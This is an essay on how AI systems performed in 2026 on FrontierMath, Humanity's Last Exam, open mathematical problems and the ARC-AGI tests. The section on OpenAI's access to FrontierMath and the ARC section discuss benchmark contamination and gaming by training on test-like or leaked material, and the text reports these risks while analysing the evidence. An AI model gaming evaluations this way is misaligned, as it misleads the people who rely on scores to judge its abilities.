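Models solved about 2% of FrontierMath when it came out. In September 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

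Tier 4 scores show how quickly this happened. The first score below comes from Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025), the next two from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date | Model or system | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | 6.3% | Original |
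| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 38% | Original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% | Corrected |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means that it missed one of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI reported that score itself, but Claude Fable 5 had already left only five problems unsolved by Epoch's figure. Yang-Hui He, describing Epoch's results in the autumn, puts OpenAI's newest models a little above 90%. By all three figures, Tier 4 is close to saturation, about a year after Epoch suggested that parts of it might last for decades.

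These scores also depend on how much computation a model may use. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. The AI co-mathematician had no limit. Some of the rise in scores therefore reflects longer attempts as well as better models.

Progress on Humanity's Last Exam has been slower. Of the five leading models tested at launch, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Lee reports a higher early figure of 13.4%. In February 2025 OpenAI's deep research, an agent that spends up to half an hour gathering information before it answers, scored 26.6%, according to Fortune (2025). A year later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record with 48.4%. In OpenAI's comparison of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra has 57.2%,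 both with access to tools.

GPT-6 Astra is about ten points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 and about eight points behind it on Humanity's Last Exam, so the best model at difficult mathematics isn't necessarily the best at expert questions in general. GPQA Diamond, an older set of graduate-level science questions, is saturated, with all six models in the same comparison scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%.

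### Which people the human scores represent

Few mathematicians have taken FrontierMath, so the models' scores don't show that they now beat mathematicians. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition the group held at MIT in 2025 with about 40 people in eight teams. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but could not use AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, the best solved about 26%, and all the teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, working alone, solved 22%, and it solved no problem that all the teams had missed.

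The competitors either had a doctorate or other advanced training, or were undergraduates with very strong competition records. But they weren't the specialists the problems were written for. Most came from around Boston, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis, and no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects tested. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning rather than knowledge, so it chose problems that needed less background or suited the participants.

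The time limit counted heavily against the human teams, and a researcher with a free week and a good library would do much better. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or less than 12 minutes each, although teammates could divide the work. Competitors who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

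Epoch tried to convert the results into a human score for all of Tiers 1–3. The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full test, and adjusting for this raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the combined score from 35% to about 52%. But the same adjustment would have given o4-mini 37%, and it scored only 19% on the full test, so the conversion is unreliable. Epoch settled on a rough human baseline of 30% to 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% on those tiers in early 2026, and later models have scored well above that.

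The competition included no Tier 4 problems. When a model solves 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems, the natural human comparison is the group of people who wrote them. Each of them could answer their own problem and perhaps a few others, but no single person could be expected to know all the fields involved. A model that scores higher than any mathematician may do so because it knows more fields, rather than because it is better at any one of them.

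The same applies to Humanity's Last Exam. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% *in their own fields*. An expert in one subject would do badly on most of the others, so the 90% is the score of a large panel of specialists, not of any individual. A model that scores 65% on the whole exam does worse than the panel would, but far better than any one of its members would.

### Mistakes in the answer key

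In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, that share had risen to 42%. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

On Tier 4, the errors affected 19 of the 50 problems. If all of them had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original version. Some of the errors were probably less damaging, but they still made the models look weaker than they were. Epoch found that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. Part of the rise from 48% in May to 88% in June therefore comes from correcting the test.

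Many mistakes got past expert authors and reviewers because the problems are long and few people are qualified to check each one. The incentives also contributed. When a problem's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly appears to fail, so a rule that rewards questions models get wrong also collects questions with incorrect official answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a related case in which the wording of one public problem contained an error, and several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

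The review may itself have been biased. If the AI mostly flagged problems where models disagreed with the key, it would have found the mistakes that lowered models' scores and missed any that raised them. The people who checked the flags could reject false alarms but were less likely to catch unflagged mistakes. Such a bias can't explain scores near 98%, but it is a reason not to read much into the last few points.

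Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers checked the same subjects and estimated about 18%. Even on the lower estimate, an expert who answered every question correctly would score about 82% in those subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts score around 90%. For the same reason, a model that scores 65% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

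### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but this became widely known only after the company announced an impressive score on it for its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. This access created an obvious risk of contamination, since OpenAI could train its models on the answers.

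Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed not to do this. The agreement was verbal, and in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, one reader urged Epoch to get it in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. Epoch's better answer is the problems it holds back, because a model that had memorised solutions should do worse on those than on the rest.

OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With so few problems, the comparison would detect wholesale memorising but could easily miss a small advantage.

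Anthropic's results are more reassuring. OpenAI has exclusive access to the problems, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, so a model can evidently do very well without that access, even if it helped OpenAI. OpenAI could still have a subtler advantage if it chose training material that resembles the problems.

### Shortcuts and repeated attempts

GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch's investigation suggested that the model had found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

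Under Epoch's rules this was fair. The problems are private, so a model can't look up their answers, and mathematicians search the literature all the time. Finding an obscure paper and seeing how it applies is a valuable skill, but it isn't the one the author meant to test, and the score is the same either way. An author who rates a problem as several weeks' work is estimating the difficulty of one method, and a system trained on far more text than any person has read will often find another.

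Scores also depend on the number of attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. Epoch ran the standard version of GPT-5.4 ten times, and it solved 38% of the problems at least once, the same share that the more expensive Pro version solved in a single run. The human teams' 35% also combines eight attempts, and the fair comparison for one run of o4-mini lies somewhere between that and the average team's 19%.

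A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten can find the solution, but not reliably. Epoch can identify the correct answer because it has the answer key, but a mathematician with a new question would have ten different numbers and no easy way to choose between them. This matters less for the newest models, which solve nearly everything on Tier 4 at the first attempt.

### What a final answer leaves out

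The best models' FrontierMath scores are good evidence that they have rare mathematical knowledge and can apply it accurately through long chains of steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* questions whether tests like this measure reasoning at all, because they mark only the answer, which a model might reach by memory, pattern-matching or a lucky shortcut. That is a reasonable worry about a single problem, but it is much less convincing when a model solves 40 of 41 private problems, many with answers dozens of digits long. A model that lacked the relevant theory could hardly produce those numbers. In Chollet's terms, the problems were new, though much of the knowledge needed to solve them was already in the training data.

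The format still leaves out much of a mathematician's job. A model never has to write a proof that would convince a sceptical reader, and it can be right for reasons it couldn't defend. It also starts with a great deal of information that a researcher lacks, because somebody has already chosen a worthwhile question, stated it precisely, and found that current methods can answer it. Yang-Hui He goes too far when he concludes that AI can now solve the typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. The problem writers could only set problems that they had already solved and that had numerical answers.

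Humanity's Last Exam has the same limits. Many of its questions also reward knowing an obscure fact, so it is hard to tell from a total score whether a model worked out the answers or recalled them.

Epoch AI's *AI in math*, summarizing an essay by Greg Burnham, lists four features of the classic reasoning test: it uses only text, its tasks are short, its answers are easy to grade, and human experts still do better than machines. Burnham argues that the makers of new tests will have to give up at least one of these features. One option is to set problems that no human expert has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of this kind, made up of 68 significant open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, though it had to supply a computer-checkable proof each time on a budget of $300.

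## Unsolved mathematical problems as a test of AI

A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, because no solution exists yet. Exam questions need an answer key, so somebody has to solve them before they can be used to test a model. Solving an open problem also adds to human knowledge, which an exam result does not. In 2026, AI systems, sometimes working closely with mathematicians, solved hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

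But a company that tries its model on open problems can announce the successes and say nothing about the rest, whereas wrong answers on an exam lower the score. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator". They build on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who also complained that outsiders often can't tell how many attempts a result took, what it cost or how much mathematicians helped.

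Solving an open problem does not always require a new idea. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. In August 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and forgotten by mathematicians, and slightly modified versions of well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the Erdős problems "in effect, a series of PR coups" for technology companies.

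### Unit distances and fluid flow

The first result that clearly went beyond this was about an easily stated Erdős problem. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. A straight row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that.

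In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement", meaning their advantage over the old ones grows as a fixed power of *n*. The mathematician Noga Alon, quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, describes the problem as "arguably the best known" in discrete geometry. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the 18-page proof.

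In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems. Other models could then solve at least some of the ten. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that often the only obstacle had been that nobody had asked a model to solve the problem.

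The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can ever break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can break down, reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

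The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, people had already found the approach, and the result is weaker evidence that AI can choose an approach itself.

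In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that a flow can break down even without an outside force. AI helped heavily with the proof, which also has a computer-checkable version.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. They cover most broad areas of mathematics. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In the first four days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

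One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, widely regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics. The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side.

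Each advance tightens the limit on how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the predicted number. The October result limits the error to roughly *x* to the power 7/8, and the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of *x*. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. For that range, the October limit is around 10²¹, or about one part in 18, and the full hypothesis would lower it to around 10¹², or one part in 18 billion.

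OpenAI also disclosed more about its methods than it had before. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. So the model made progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

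On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, or about 250,000 pages based on the figure in Forshaw (2026), *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Lean's community certified it as correct the next afternoon, although nobody could have read it all in that time.

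*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks on the proof. Specialists had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

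These checks can't show how much of the work was Claude's. The best evidence of that is Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By that account, Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline starts with one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November. The result is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, with the AI doing a large share of the difficult work. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize.

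### Twenty headlines from a 2% success rate

Suppose an AI can solve 2% of 1,000 famous open problems. Its owner tries it on all of them and announces the 20 solutions, which newspapers report accurately without mentioning the 980 failures. The AI would have a 2% chance of solving a problem picked at random from the list, but someone who read only the headlines might reasonably conclude that it can solve almost anything. A much stronger AI that solved 20 out of 40 problems would produce the same headlines.

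The example may be close to what happened in August. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, repeats a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would also be a 2% success rate. The rumour is second-hand at best, though the blogger finds the number plausible.

A low success rate doesn't make the successes less impressive. A person who solved 20 famous problems would be one of the greatest mathematicians in history, even if they had failed at 980 others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results like the unit distance proof as an existence proof, meaning that they show AI *can* make highly significant contributions to research. One success is enough to show that. Predicting how the AI will do on the next problem also requires knowing how many problems it has attempted.

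The 20 solved problems are also the ones that suited the AI, not a random sample of the 1,000. If most of them needed an obscure theorem, for example, solving them would mainly be evidence of wide reading.

### Problems chosen in advance

Researchers can supply the missing denominator by fixing the list of problems before any AI tries them. Epoch AI has done this twice.

FrontierMath: Open Problems began in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the launch announcement, describes it as a preregistration of how interesting the problems are, so that nobody can call a problem trivial just because a machine has solved it. Epoch also said in advance that a solution would count for less if people had supplied the main idea, if an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, or if a supercomputer had found the answer just by searching.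 Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels of significance.

| Level | What a solution would mean | Example from the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old | A graph that proves a bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with this as typical work | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
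| Major advance | The typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23 |
| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics | A method for recognising knots that one crossing change can untie |

In March, two people got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was at the lowest level, and Epoch AI later dropped it as not notable enough. In August, a team of mathematicians using AI solved the M23 problem, a major advance. One of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's, so Epoch recorded the solution as human. The same month, three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch provisionally credited that solution to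 AI. Epoch had to withdraw the knot problem, which was at the top level, because its checking program could have missed a correct solution.

By September, so many solutions were joint work that Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. Epoch publishes no percentage score because it retires each problem once somebody solves it. A perfect score may be impossible anyway, since Epoch guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the kind it asks for.

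FrontierMath Erdős scores models on 68 unsolved problems, which Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult. Each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by settling two problems in Lean, which cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. The four other models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with bigger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The Lean requirement makes the test considerably harder than just finding a proof. The 18-page unit distance proof took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

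Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, had been solved by 29 October. Two months earlier, none had been. The count includes any solutions by people, but many of the 17 came from OpenAI's October release.

For comparison, First Proof (2026) uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. A model can't look up the answers, but everyone knows that a fairly short proof exists for each problem. In October, thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

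| Set of problems | Solved | Who solved them, and how |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third batch: 10 problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages | 7 | GPT-6 Astra alone, for $36 |
| The same 10 problems | 9 | ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, for $1,888 |
| FrontierMath Erdős: 68 problems | 2 | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each at up to $300, in Lean |
| The same 68 problems | 5 | GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts costing over $220,000 |
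| The same 68 problems | 17 | Anyone, by 29 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's October list: about 4,000 problems | 372, at least in part | An internal OpenAI model |

The rates vary from 3% to 90%, so no single figure describes how good AI is at research mathematics. AI can solve most problems that have a short proof within reach of current methods. It can also solve a minority of the problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, and that share is rising quickly.

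djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls AI systems superhuman at solving open problems. That is fair when the comparison is with any one person, since no mathematician could make progress on 372 open problems in a whole career. The mathematical community as a whole is a much higher standard, and it had already solved nearly half the problems in Bloom's catalogue, though it had decades to do so.

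### Was the Riemann hypothesis different?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, accepts that the earlier results may reflect selection, since AI might have been solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. But he argues, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that the Riemann hypothesis was different because it was the one result people had "named, in advance" as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

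The argument is sound within its limits, and we can illustrate it with rough numbers. A weak AI might be able to solve 2% of famous problems, and a strong one half. Either could produce twenty headlines about solved problems. But if we name one problem beforehand, the weak AI has a 2% chance of solving it and the strong one 50%, so the strong AI is 25 times as likely to solve it.

That calculation assumes that people named only one problem. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, unintentionally gives a reason to doubt this. He remembered a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as an early use of the Riemann hypothesis in this way, but when he looked it up, he found that it used P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation. If people named several problems, the chance that a weak AI would solve at least one of them would be higher than 2%.

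Clay's list is a fairer test, because the institute fixed it in 2000 and can't have chosen problems to suit a language model. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by the start of 2026. Two more were solved that year with the help of AI. If an AI had an independent 2% chance of solving each of the six remaining problems, it would solve two or more about 0.6% of the time. With a 50% chance on each, it would do so 89% of the time. The problems aren't equally hard, and companies surely put more effort into famous ones. Even so, it is hard to argue that AI solves only 2% of famous problems.

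Forecasters had not expected a proof so soon. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. About a month before the announcement, Tao had suggested 2050. Claude itself, when asked, gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Since the announcement, the chance betting markets give of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 has risen from 5% to over 50% in a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

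One response to these failed forecasts is that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, concedes this but says that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than everyone thinks. Both points are reasonable, and they show how badly people predict which problems will be hard for machines.

The same weakness affects Yudkowsky's argument. Naming a problem in advance rules out cherry-picking, but the people who named it could still be wrong about what a solution would mean, as researchers were about chess. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who later helped check the Riemann proof, said in 2024 that an AI able to produce one was "not one I'd want to meet". He was predicting the AI's other abilities, and the proof alone can't confirm that prediction.

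Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including AI research. This claim covers only verifiable tasks, and models still do worse at work where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

### Searching for a proof and having an idea

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and a good checker can make a weak ability look strong. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts, and Lean will automatically identify the valid proof. When Epoch launched its open problems in January, it warned that mathematics, like chess and Go, might turn out to be unusually easy for AI because it is formal.

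The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes fit that description, but most of the October results don't. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and the company told Dent (2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*) that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, too little for thousands of full attempts. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, the kind of result a blind search would be best at finding. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements.

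GPT-6 Astra attempted the Erdős problems repeatedly, solving one in all six attempts and another in all four. Its 172 attempts on the problems it never solved produced no recorded breakthrough. If it had relied on luck, its successes would have been scattered across many problems. Its reliable success on only a few looks more like a limited ability than luck.

The breadth of the work also suggests that AI is doing more than search. First Proof's ten problems ranged from geometry to statistics, and at least one AI system solved each of them. The Riemann proof carries an idea from a simpler setting into the theory of automorphic forms, a technically demanding part of number theory, and Alpöge was astonished by how much mathematics it brought together. AI is also contributing to many ordinary, unpublicized papers. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using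 AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

Bloom draws the narrower conclusion, in commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, that AI has so far filled gaps within existing mathematics, often in creative and unexpected ways, but has not extended its boundary with new techniques. He wrote that before the autumn results, and the Riemann proof may be an exception, since Alpöge describes one of the ideas behind it as "new and shocking". But filling gaps is hard to distinguish from extending the boundary, because most mathematicians also work by combining known methods. Even if Bloom is right, combining ideas from distant fields in a way that every specialist had missed is a broad ability within mathematics, much broader than skill at chess.

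### Proofs that nobody has understood

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should do more than establish that a theorem is true. Traditionally, mathematicians could understand a proof and share its ideas, and in principle anyone could check it without trusting somebody else. A formal proof of 250,000 pages offers none of this to a human reader. We know that the theorem is true, but only by relying on machines.

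This is a serious objection to the idea that AI has already given mathematicians what they want. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in the October papers if they understood them. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, likewise suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be the bottleneck. But this is a weaker objection to the claim that the AI is capable. If a person found a correct proof and explained it badly, we would criticise the explanation without doubting their mathematical ability.

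A proof that is unreadable now may also become readable. On 25 November, a version of the Riemann proof appeared with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that the shorter version also passed the checks. Mathematicians could read the first unit distance proof from the start because it was short enough.

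Explaining a proof is a separate ability from finding one, and AI systems are noticeably worse at it. First Proof's reviewers judged explanation and citation as well as correctness. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers received negative average scores, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The mathematician Melissa Lee, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, which was among those solved in October. He told her it "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

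## Puzzles most people can solve: the ARC-AGI tests

FrontierMath collects problems that almost nobody can solve. François Chollet took the opposite approach with the ARC-AGI tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which consist of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge but that machines, at first, could not. Nearly everyone would fail at research mathematics, but a model that fails at a puzzle most adults can solve in half a minute seems to lack something that most adults have.

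### Grid puzzles with a hidden rule

Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, alongside the definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of the public puzzles, a grid of three rows and three columns becomes a grid of nine rows and nine columns. Here is an invented example that follows the same rule, with squares for coloured cells and dots for empty ones:

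```
■ · ■         ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
· ■ ·   →     · ■ · · · · · ■ ·
· · ·         · · · · · · · · ·
              · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
              · · · · ■ · · · ·
              · · · · · · · · ·
              · · · · · · · · ·
              · · · · · · · · ·
              · · · · · · · · ·
```

Each coloured cell on the left becomes a copy of the whole small grid, and each empty cell becomes an empty block. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little, and three or four examples are too few for a program that needs a large dataset to learn.

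The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched combinations of steps that people had written in advance. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, though not on the ones in the test.

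ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition solved 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner solved 91.25%. One model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. These scores come from different sets of puzzles, but a model that small is unlikely to have anything like general intelligence, so moderate success on ARC-AGI-2 evidently doesn't require it.

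Training on similar puzzles may explain some of the progress. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as bare numbers without naming the test. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code in the published puzzles. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't solve this problem if they resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model generate and attempt millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

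### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player makes a move, so fast reactions are no advantage. A model is essentially told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

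One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells players that it is a maze, what the guards do or where to go. Players have to press keys, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning and test the guess. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players have learned. Each game has at least six levels.

The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They rejected later levels that a player could win by pressing keys at random. To make sure the games differed, they checked whether a single program could solve two of them in less than half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This test puts into practice Chollet's idea of measuring tasks by the length of the programs that solve them.

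ARC Prize made 25 of the 135 games public as a demonstration. It keeps the other 110 private, using half to test commercial models and half for its competition. The private games are harder and have different rules, so practising on the public ones helps as little as possible.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. People received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They tried about nine games each, with one attempt per game, and staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on a game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level.

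ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This is true by design, since it dropped or revised any game that fewer than two people could finish, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two out of 14 finished bp35.

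Some of the failures reflect impatience more than inability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, well short of the time limit, and a player who gave up on one game could move on to another that might pay $5 sooner. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games with very little effort, but it can't know how many of the others would have succeeded if they had kept trying.

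### How the scoring works

A player who tries every possible move will eventually finish many games without understanding them. ARC Prize therefore scores *action efficiency*, which compares the number of moves a player needs on a first encounter with the number that people needed. The score for one level is:

> Level score = (human baseline ÷ moves the player took)², up to a maximum of 115%

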